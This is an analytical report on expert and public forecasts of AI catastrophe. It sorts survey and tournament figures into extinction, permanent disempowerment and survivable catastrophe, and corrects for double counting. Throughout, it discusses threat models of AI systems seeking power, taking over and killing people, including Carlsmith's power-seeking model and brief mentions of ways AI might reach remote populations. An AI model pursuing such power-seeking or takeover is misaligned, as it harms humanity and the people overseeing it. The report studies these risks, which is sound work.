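# How forecasts of AI catastrophe divide between extinction, disempowerment and partial catastrophe

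## The three outcomes and how they overlap

Forecasts of AI catastrophe vary enormously, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they have answered different questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by then, according to Rose Hadshar's account, written with the institute. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe a much larger survey, from October 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Most of its 2,778 AI researchers gave one probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, but that figure doesn't separate the probability of extinction from that of disempowerment.

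### What each outcome means

Extinction means that no humans remain. A forecasting question needs a test that a judge could apply, so the tournament's organisers also counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. Under that rule, humanity would count as extinct even if 3,000 people survived.

Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their collective future. It can result from an AI takeover, in which AI systems that no human group controls seize effectively all power, though a takeover may instead end in extinction. Disempowerment could also happen without any seizure of power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 paper, quotes Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues on what they call gradual disempowerment, in which many interacting social systems each drift away from human influence. For example, a company that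 lets software run its hiring and a ministry that lets software write its budget each give up a little control, and at some point people may be unable to take it back.

A permanent human dictatorship maintained with AI is harder to classify. A few humans hold power, so AI has not taken over, but humanity as a whole has lost its say over the future. The rest of this report counts it as disempowerment.

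A partial catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, or does comparable damage, but leaves recovery possible. The threshold for a large share is a matter of choice. The tournament's organisers set it at the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, which today would mean over 800 million people. Scholars often speak of global catastrophic risks, which include some disasters that would lead to extinction and others that would not. The term has no single sharp definition, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*.

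Existential catastrophe is the broadest of these terms. It means the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, wrote of risks that threaten to destroy that potential, and set aside "new dark ages" as terrible but short of the bar. Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes fixed for good:

- Extinction leaves a world without humans.
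- Unrecoverable collapse leaves humans without civilisation.
- Unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilisation standing, but in a form with little or no value.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves gives examples of the outcomes other than extinction. A nuclear war or pandemic might reduce the survivors to subsistence, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery.

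Greaves also shows why existential catastrophe does not correspond exactly to extinction or disempowerment. Those terms describe what happens to people, while existential catastrophe is a judgement about how much value the future has lost. Greaves argues that if AI systems with human levels of intelligence and sentience replaced humanity and flourished, the change need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. A forecaster who accepts this could give human extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe. Another might expect people to live well under AI rule and doubt that most of humanity's potential had been lost. Two people who expect the same events can therefore report different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

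Permanence is also hard to define and to verify. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling before humans die out. Greaves thinks it should still count as an existential catastrophe, so "permanent" has to mean something like "very unlikely to be reversed". A judge in the year 2100 could count the dead from an AI disaster, but even under this looser definition could only estimate whether the survivors had permanently lost control. This makes it much harder to write a question with a checkable answer about disempowerment than about deaths.

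### How public figures blur them

Much of the public debate uses p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability of an AI disaster. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use it for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Scribner's list includes Elon Musk's p(doom) of around 20% and an estimate of 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Readers cannot tell from these numbers who is more worried about extinction without knowing which outcome each man had in mind.

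The term "x-risk" has the same problem. It is short for "existential risk", which Ord uses to include collapse and dystopia. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) tells readers that he uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI.

Headlines can obscure which outcome a warning concerns. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports a warning from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, but his quoted words concern "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people could survive. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. A safety researcher at Anthropic had meanwhile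 given a chance of more than 10% that AI "could kill all humans", according to CBS News in September 2026, and the headline in Tom's Hardware makes clear that this estimate covered ten years. People who skim the news would remember "about 10%" in both cases, although the outcomes and periods have little in common.

### Sorting futures without double counting

Extinction meets every death threshold, because if everyone has died, so has more than a tenth of humanity. The tournament experts' 12% therefore includes their probability of extinction. A decline over many decades, for instance through falling births, might be an exception, since it need not kill a tenth of today's population in any five-year window.

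Disempowerment can occur with few deaths or with billions, because the death toll alone does not determine who holds power afterwards. A totalitarian dystopia could arrive with little or no bloodshed, as *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out, whereas an unrecoverable collapse would probably involve many deaths. A violent AI takeover could kill billions and leave the survivors under AI rule, while a pandemic could kill just as many and leave human governments in charge of the recovery.

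Anyone who adds published figures together will therefore count some futures more than once. Adding 12% and 3% counts extinction twice. Adding the survey's 5% as well counts it a third time, and counts twice every takeover that kills billions but spares some people. Probabilities add up properly only when the categories exclude one another. The following four do, provided that each future goes into the first one that fits:

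1. Extinction (*E*): no humans remain.
2. Disempowerment with survivors (*D*): humans remain but have permanently lost control, whatever the death toll.
3. Survivable catastrophe with control kept (*S*): a partial catastrophe strikes, and people can still recover and direct their own future.
4. None of these (*N*).

For any date, *E* + *D* + *S* + *N* = 100%. If a disaster kills a fifth of humanity in 2040 and extinction follows in 2080, that future counts only as extinction in a forecast for 2100. A takeover that humans later reverse does not count as disempowerment, but it counts as a survivable catastrophe if it did enough damage.

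This report classes unrecoverable collapse as disempowerment with survivors, because the survivors cannot rebuild a civilisation that could shape its own future. This stretches the word "disempowerment", since nobody rules the survivors, and the stretch matters for anyone who wants to know how well they live.

| Example future | Deaths | Human control | Permanent loss | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
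| Criminals use AI to design a pathogen that kills 15% of humanity in two years; governments rebuild | Over 1 billion | Kept | No | Survivable catastrophe |
| AI systems seize power and kill everyone | Everyone | No one left to hold it | Yes | Extinction |
| AI systems seize power in a one-year war that kills half of humanity, then rule the rest | About 4 billion | Lost | Yes | Disempowerment with survivors |
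| Institutions hand decisions to AI over decades until people cannot take them back | Few or none | Lost | Yes | Disempowerment with survivors |
| AI systems start a war that kills most people within a year, and civilisation never returns | Most of humanity | Lost | Yes | Disempowerment with survivors |

A question about the death of a tenth of humanity would cover every future in the table except the gradual handover. The survey's combined question would cover every future except the pathogen, if respondents count collapse as disempowerment. The two questions would then share three of the five futures, and each would cover one that the other leaves out.

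A little algebra shows how much the published types of question can recover. Call the survey's combined probability *B* and the probability of passing the 10% death threshold *T*. Then

*B* = *E* + *D*

*T* = *E* + *D*′ + *S*′

where *D*′ and *S*′ are the parts of *D* and *S* in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Suppose one forecaster gave *T* = 12%, *E* = 3% and *B* = 5%, all for the same date. Subtraction gives *D* = 2%. The other 9 points of *T* belong to disasters with survivors, but some of those may be bloody takeovers. Since *D*′ cannot exceed 2%, survivable disasters above the threshold account for somewhere between 7% and 9%. Pinning the figure down would take another question, about how many people die when humans lose control. With the real figures even this much is unsafe, because the 12% and 3% come from the tournament's AI experts and the 5% comes from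 a different group of people, who answered a year later.

### Dates, conditions and averages

A probability by a date is cumulative. It covers the whole period from now until that date, so it cannot fall as the date moves further away. A 10% chance of an event within one year is therefore a far more alarming forecast than a 10% chance within ten. Some questions have no date. According to the preprint of the large survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), one version of the combined question covered the next 100 years and the other two set no time limit. Economic models generally need a hazard instead, which is the chance per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet.

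A conditional probability is the chance of one event, assuming another has occurred. Multiplying it by the chance of the other event gives the chance of both. Hadshar sets out a forecast for 2070 that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built this way. Carlsmith gave 65% to its becoming possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities, the capacity to plan and strategic awareness. Given that, he put 80% on there being strong incentives to build and deploy them. Given both, he put 40% on its being much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still tempting to deploy. Given all of this, he put 65% on some deployed systems seeking power with severe effects, such as more than a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 14% chance that all four happen.

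The same rule links takeover to extinction. If the chance of a takeover is 10% and half of takeovers would end in extinction, the chance of extinction through takeover is 5%. If only a tenth of them would, the chance is 1%. Readers easily miss a condition when someone quotes only the number. For example, Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad the long-run effects of AI would be, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Respondents were asked to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would exist at some point.

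The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. A minority with very high estimates raises the mean but barely moves the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered one version of the survey's combined question, so it is accurate to say either that the typical researcher answered 5% or that researchers answered 16% on average.

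The difference between two medians is also not necessarily the median difference. Suppose three forecasters give 4%, 12% and 40% for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and, in the same order, 3%, 11% and 2% for extinction. The medians are 12% and 3%, the same as the tournament experts' figures, and they differ by 9 points. But the forecasters' own gaps are 1, 1 and 38 points, with a median of 1. The tournament's medians therefore do not show that the median expert put 9% on a disaster short of extinction. Subtracting means does give the mean difference, if the same people answer both questions.

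### Why economists need the split

Economists who weigh faster growth from AI against the risk of catastrophe have to estimate the loss from each outcome, which depends on who survives, what they consume and whether the loss is permanent. Extinction ends all consumption permanently. A survivable catastrophe leaves fewer people, who are probably poorer for a time, but growth can resume. Disempowerment is harder to value because the economy might boom under AI control while the surviving humans receive a generous share of it, or almost none. Gowers calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves over eight million lives in expectation, because extinction would kill everyone. The same cut in the probability of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity saves about 800,000. For a takeover that kills nobody, the calculation gives zero, even though every later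 generation would have lost control of its future.

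## Surveys that ask about extinction and disempowerment together

The best-known expert forecasts of AI catastrophe do not separate extinction from disempowerment, a split that economists need. They come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods that the 2024 results were coming soon, but they do not seem to have appeared. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark.

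That same month, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Because this result is a policy preference, it can't be converted into a probability of extinction. The 2023 figures therefore remain the main evidence, although AI has advanced a great deal since researchers gave them.

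### Who answered, and what each person saw

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2022 survey drew 738 responses. For 2023, the team added four more venues and tried to reach everyone who had published at any of the six in the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that they collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Emails to 1,607 people bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 (15%) took part. AI Impacts offered each participant $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, after a pilot in which people offered money responded at a substantially higher rate. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views on extinction would not affect whether they took part.

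To keep the survey short, the team gave each of many questions to only a random subset of respondents. The combined question about extinction and disempowerment had three versions, and each respondent saw at most one. Random assignment makes the three groups alike on average, so any difference between their answers comes from the wording or from chance differences between the groups. The drawback is that nobody can check whether the same person would have answered two versions consistently.

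The versions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit:

| Cause named | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

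The medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed. Kauk calculated that the middle 90% of answers to the version in the top row ranged from 0% to 70%.

### Why the narrower question got the higher median

The median probability was twice as high for "inability to control" as for "future AI advances", even though losing control of AI systems is only one way in which AI advances could lead to catastrophe. A government or a terrorist group might also use AI to do terrible harm on purpose. Anyone who answered both versions of the question consistently would therefore give "future AI advances" at least as high a probability as "inability to control".

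Different people answered the two versions, so no individual need have been inconsistent. Round numbers could explain much of the difference between the medians. People asked for a probability tend to give answers such as 5% or 10%, and few choose 7%, so the median can jump from one round number to the next. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more was 47% in one version and 51% in the other. Because the second share is just over half, the median rose from 5% to 10%. A difference of about four percentage points was enough to double the median, and luck in the random assignment could plausibly produce a difference of that size.

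Luck is a weaker explanation for the 3.2-percentage-point gap between the means. If the wording had no effect, two random groups of these sizes would differ by that much less than one time in a hundred, given how widely the answers varied. The 2022 edition showed the same pattern in much smaller groups, with medians of 5% and 10% again and means of 15.7% and 20.5%. So the wording probably mattered too. A question that names a mechanism may make the catastrophe easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have assumed that humans would be unable to control AI and estimated only the probability of catastrophe if that happened. The survey has no data that could separate these explanations.

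Whatever the cause, comparing groups is an unreliable way to split the total. Dividing one median by the other here would imply that loss of control accounts for 200% of the risk from AI.

The time limit made less difference than one might expect. The mean was 14.4% for the next 100 years and 16.2% with no time limit. At face value, this puts nearly nine-tenths of the risk within the next century, but the gap is small enough that it could be random variation. AI Impacts draws a more cautious conclusion from the medians, which were both 5%. If the typical researcher sees at least a 5% chance within 100 years, they must also see at least a 5% chance over all time.

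### The question about "extremely bad" outcomes

Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey also answered the question about the long-run effects of AI, on the assumption that machines would eventually outperform human workers at every task. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, the same as in 2016 and 2022, and the mean was 9%. One in ten respondents gave it at least 25%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also cites a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which the median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%.

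Grace and her colleagues noticed that the 5% median for "extremely bad" outcomes was close to the medians for the combined question. They suggested that most of the outcomes respondents had in mind might therefore be extinction or a comparable disempowerment.

The inference is shaky, because two questions can have similar medians even if respondents had different events in mind. The means also differ, at 9% for extremely bad outcomes and 14% to 19% for the combined question. If anything, the first should be higher, because that question assumes very capable machines will exist, which should raise the risk. Extremely bad outcomes should also include extinction and most kinds of permanent disempowerment. Respondents had to divide 100% among five options, which may have lowered their estimates, since the format of an answer can change it greatly. Some may also regard disempowerment as bad but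 not extremely bad.

Even a perfect match between the two answers would not separate the probability of extinction from that of disempowerment. Suppose one group of researchers gives 5% to extinction and 0% to disempowerment, while another gives 0.5% to extinction and 4.5% to disempowerment. If everyone thinks both outcomes are extremely bad, both groups will answer 5% to the combined question and 5% to the question about extremely bad outcomes. Their answers would be identical, even though the extinction share *E*/*B* is 100% in the first group and 10% in the second.

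In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 36% of researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Humanity could survive such a catastrophe, so the question covers partial catastrophes as well as extinction. It did not ask researchers to estimate a probability.

### What safety leaders meant by disempowerment

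In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The question did not mention AI, so these figures include other causes. One respondent expected most of the danger to come from the later effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

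These figures are much higher than those of the AI researchers, at least partly because of who was asked. People who already think these risks are worth devoting their careers to are more likely to attend such a meeting. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and had given them influential memos to read before polling them. The organisers accepted the point about selection but doubted that the memos had much effect, since many attendees probably answered before reading them.

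Respondents' comments are more useful here than the averages. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and noted that such a future need not be bad. This respondent did not give a total, but if it were 25%, the group's median, disempowerment would account for more than 15 of those percentage points.

Other respondents drew the boundary of disempowerment in different places:

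- One would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans in their present form were gone.
- Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. A deliberate handover to a successor species that kept many human values would fall outside the definition, even with AI systems in charge.
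- Someone else found the term hard to define at all, and asked how much control most people have over their time today.

Two people who expect the same future could therefore give very different totals if they define disempowerment differently. Suppose both see a 5% chance of extinction and a 30% chance that AI systems end up in charge while still respecting human values. Someone who counts any loss of control as disempowerment would answer 35%, and someone who counts only the loss of human values would answer 5%. Extinction makes up about 14% of the first total and all of the second.

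Some of the disempowerment that attendees feared may be by humans using AI rather than by AI systems. When asked how resources should be reallocated, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on the risk of takeover by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the respondents leaned slightly towards less effort on the risk of takeover by AI systems themselves. These answers are about where extra work would help, so they do not show which kind of takeover people thought more likely. But a combined probability that includes both kinds cannot be used as an estimate of AI takeover alone.

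One attendee doubted that the outcomes are so distinct, arguing that giving up control would probably go badly and make extinction quite likely. If that is right, a high probability of disempowerment is a reason to assign a high probability to extinction too.

### The same wording for an audience and for machines

Two other studies from 2026 reused AI Impacts' question. In March the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, polled an audience at Harvard before and after an event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven probability ranges as answers. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 29 people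 raised their estimate and six lowered it. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs.

The figures do not represent the public's view, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and the added assumption probably pushed the answers up. They do show how much the combined number can move. Although the audience had spent about an hour on arguments that AI could kill everyone, the answers do not separate the increase for extinction from the increase for disempowerment.

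Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the first version of AI Impacts' question, word for word, and averaged five answers from each. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Answers from the researchers AI Impacts surveyed had varied five times as much. Models picked loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers, ahead of competitive pressure, accidents within organisations and malicious use. This doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment either, because humans could lose control and survive.

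This agreement is weaker evidence for 10% than 241 independent opinions would be. Averaging many people's guesses can improve accuracy when their errors differ and partly cancel out. Language models are likely to share errors, because they learn from much of the same human writing, which probably includes AI Impacts' question and the published answers to it, and because developers train them in similar ways to give acceptable replies. Their answers could therefore match just as well if the figure in that writing were wrong. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and more may have relied on them without mentioning it.

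The agreement does mean that people who ask a chatbot about the risk are likely to hear a narrower range of views than they would get from researchers. Repeating the exercise could show whether the chatbots' answers change over time. Typical estimates rose with a model's price, from about 7% at the cheap end to 13% at the expensive end. The expensive models may be more capable and so assess the danger more accurately, or they may have been trained differently. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones, possibly because their training data overlapped more. Kauk suggests it might help to withhold the published estimates from training and see whether the models still give similar numbers.

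### Public p(doom) figures

The probabilities that prominent people give in interviews often cover even more outcomes than the surveys do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Extinction and permanent disempowerment would both qualify, and so might a war or pandemic that wrecked civilisation for a generation, even if people then recovered. His figure could therefore include part of *S*, the category of survivable catastrophes, as well as *E* + *D*, so it is not directly comparable with the surveys' *E* + *D*. The Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", which is equally open to interpretation.

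Lists of such figures omit what little detail the speakers gave. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) prints eleven of them, from less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that people define "doom" differently, but it describes the 14.4% mean from AI Impacts' 100-year question as the surveyed researchers' estimate of extinction risk. That question also covered disempowerment.

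The Anthropic researcher's September 2026 estimate of more than 10% is closer to a forecast of extinction than most p(doom) figures, because it covers only that outcome. But the statement CBS News reported used the word "could", so it is not entirely clear whether the figure is the chance that AI will kill everyone or the chance that it will become able to.

### Do the surveys exaggerate the risk?

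When the 2023 results came out, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* included objections from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them reflected the viewpoint of people who fear doom, and he objected that some required respondents to assume machines that outperform humans at every task. The question about extremely bad outcomes did include that assumption, but the three combined questions had higher means without it, so the assumption cannot have produced the headline figure.

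Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This is a fair complaint about how much thought went into each answer, and Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. But more detail might not lower the estimates, since respondents gave higher answers to the version that named loss of control than to the version that named no mechanism.

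Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left the main conferences on AI and ethics out of its survey. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore survey invitations, which would leave respondents who are more junior or keen to be heard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. The missing ethics conferences are a real gap, but nobody knows whether including their authors would have raised or lowered the estimates.

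Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on existential risk from AI. In response, Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. She adds in the FAQ that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of the money goes to respondents.

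The 85% who did not respond are a more serious worry, since people who fear AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. AI Impacts has several answers:

- Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction.
- If the least worried 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the combined question, correcting for both would still leave the median at 5%.
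- Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest.
- Women were less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment.

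This evidence makes it unlikely that a small group of worried respondents produced the 5% median. A subtler bias is still possible, because nobody knows what the researchers who didn't respond think. If every one of them would have answered zero, which is the most sceptical assumption possible, only about one in twelve of all the researchers reached would give extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more. That assumption is far-fetched, but it shows how much the result depends on the respondents being typical.

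A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024, seems at first to contradict AI Impacts. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers that the survey "suggests not". Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought them roughly equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. AI Impacts replies that the survey had a response rate of only 4% and a less transparent way of choosing whom to ask.

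The two results are compatible in any case, because someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe. In AI Impacts' own survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

Grace explains that AI Impacts added disempowerment to the question because it cared about any outcome that would effectively end humanity, whether or not every person died. She accepts that this leaves the probability of literal extinction unclear and that headlines calling the result "risk of extinction" can mislead, especially if the two outcomes bring different causes to mind. She also sees some evidence that extinction makes up a small part of the total, since some respondents wrote in about other disasters and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. These comments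 are weak evidence because they come only from people who chose to write them, and they include no figure for extinction's share. Still, they make it risky to assume that most of the 5% is extinction.

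## Forecasts that separate outcomes by number of deaths

A simple way to separate extinction from lesser disasters is by number of deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked separately about extinction and about the death of a tenth of humanity. The ratio of the AI experts' medians for 2100 suggests that extinction makes up about a quarter of the probability of an AI catastrophe on that scale. For superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts, the share is just under a fifth.

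### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or other threats to humanity. Only 30 AI experts gave forecasts for AI catastrophe and 29 for extinction from AI, compared with 88 superforecasters. Hadshar describes four stages in which participants discussed the questions in teams, wrote up their reasons and revised their forecasts. Their answers probably reflect much more thought than survey answers.

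Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe and the probability that it would cause extinction, each for 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction was defined using the population floor of 5,000 described earlier.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours that the team thought of these as two types of "existential catastrophe" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). This is a looser use of the term than Ord's, since humanity could lose a tenth of its people and still recover.

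Nobody would be alive to collect a reward for correctly forecasting extinction, and forecasts of lesser disasters by 2100 will be resolved too late for a reward to motivate most people. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored best. People who are good at this may also be good at forecasting events. Some evidence supports this for short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether it holds over decades. The organisers also offered prizes for well-argued explanations.

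The experts may not be typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that experts who agreed to spend months debating existential risks were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Those who stayed rarely changed their minds, although the organisers paid people for persuading others.

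### Why extinction's share grows over time

The medians give each group's view of the two outcomes. The table also shows extinction as a share of catastrophe, which is one median divided by the other:

| Group | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts | Extinction share | 6% | 22% | 25% |
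| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction share | 1% | 4% | 18% |

These shares are approximate, because a ratio of two medians may differ from the median person's own ratio. But in both groups, extinction's share rises with each later date.

One likely reason is that killing everyone requires much more capable AI than killing a tenth of humanity. Participants who doubted that AI could cause extinction argued that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort of finding and killing them. This is a strong argument against extinction, but it does little to rule out a disaster that kills 800 million people in cities. It also weakens as AI becomes more powerful. Other participants described ways AI systems might kill remote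 populations without hunting them down, such as cooling the planet or using up resources that humans need to survive.

Extinction could also make up a larger share of catastrophes in longer-range forecasts, because it may come years after the initial disaster. Suppose an AI disaster kills a tenth of humanity in 2048 and the last survivors die in 2060. A forecast that ends in 2050 counts this only as a catastrophe, while one that ends in 2100 also counts it as extinction.

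The figures for 2030 are too small to support much analysis. The superforecasters' median for extinction by then was one in a million. If it had been one in 100,000, which feels almost the same to most people, the share would have been 10% instead of 1%. Karger said in the same interview that researchers do not yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events.

Between 2050 and 2100, the experts' probability of catastrophe rises by 7 percentage points and their probability of extinction by 1.9, so extinction accounts for 27% of the added risk. For superforecasters, the increases are 1.4 and 0.35 points, and extinction's share is 25%. The shares are almost the same, although the experts expect about five times as much added risk. The shares differ mainly between 2030 and 2050, when extinction accounts for 23% of the experts' increase and 4% of the superforecasters'. This would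 make sense if superforecasters expected very powerful AI to arrive later, and the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that AI experts generally expected some capabilities somewhat sooner.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from the 0.225% the same people had given without that assumption. The experts' median was 6%, up from 2%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. The organisers didn't ask the matching question about catastrophe, so we can't tell whether assuming AGI would also have raised extinction's share of the total catastrophe risk.

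### AI compared with other dangers

In superforecasters' estimates, extinction makes up far more of the risk from AI than of the risk from nuclear weapons. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. Extinction therefore accounts for about 18% of the risk from AI, compared with about 2% for nuclear weapons and about 1% for engineered pathogens. A government using these estimates would rank nuclear war above AI at the 10% threshold but below it for extinction.

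Participants' spending choices fit this pattern. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risk, both groups gave the largest share to AI. Superforecasters may have given extra weight to extinction, or may have thought that work on nuclear risk was already better funded.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers saw less risk from AI, and extinction made up less of that risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, the median forecasts for 2100 were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, so extinction made up about 5% of the risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the medians were 3% and 0.24%, or 8% of the risk, but that group had only five members. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may know, so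 their scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than foresight.

### What the first results revealed

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. One of these tests was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

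The experts' better record on AI is less impressive than it looks, because all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models and are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there they were less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The AI and climate experts were not necessarily the same people, but a general tendency to expect rapid technological change would produce both results.

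Across all the questions that experts answered in their own fields, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer the tournament's medians to any one participant's p(doom).

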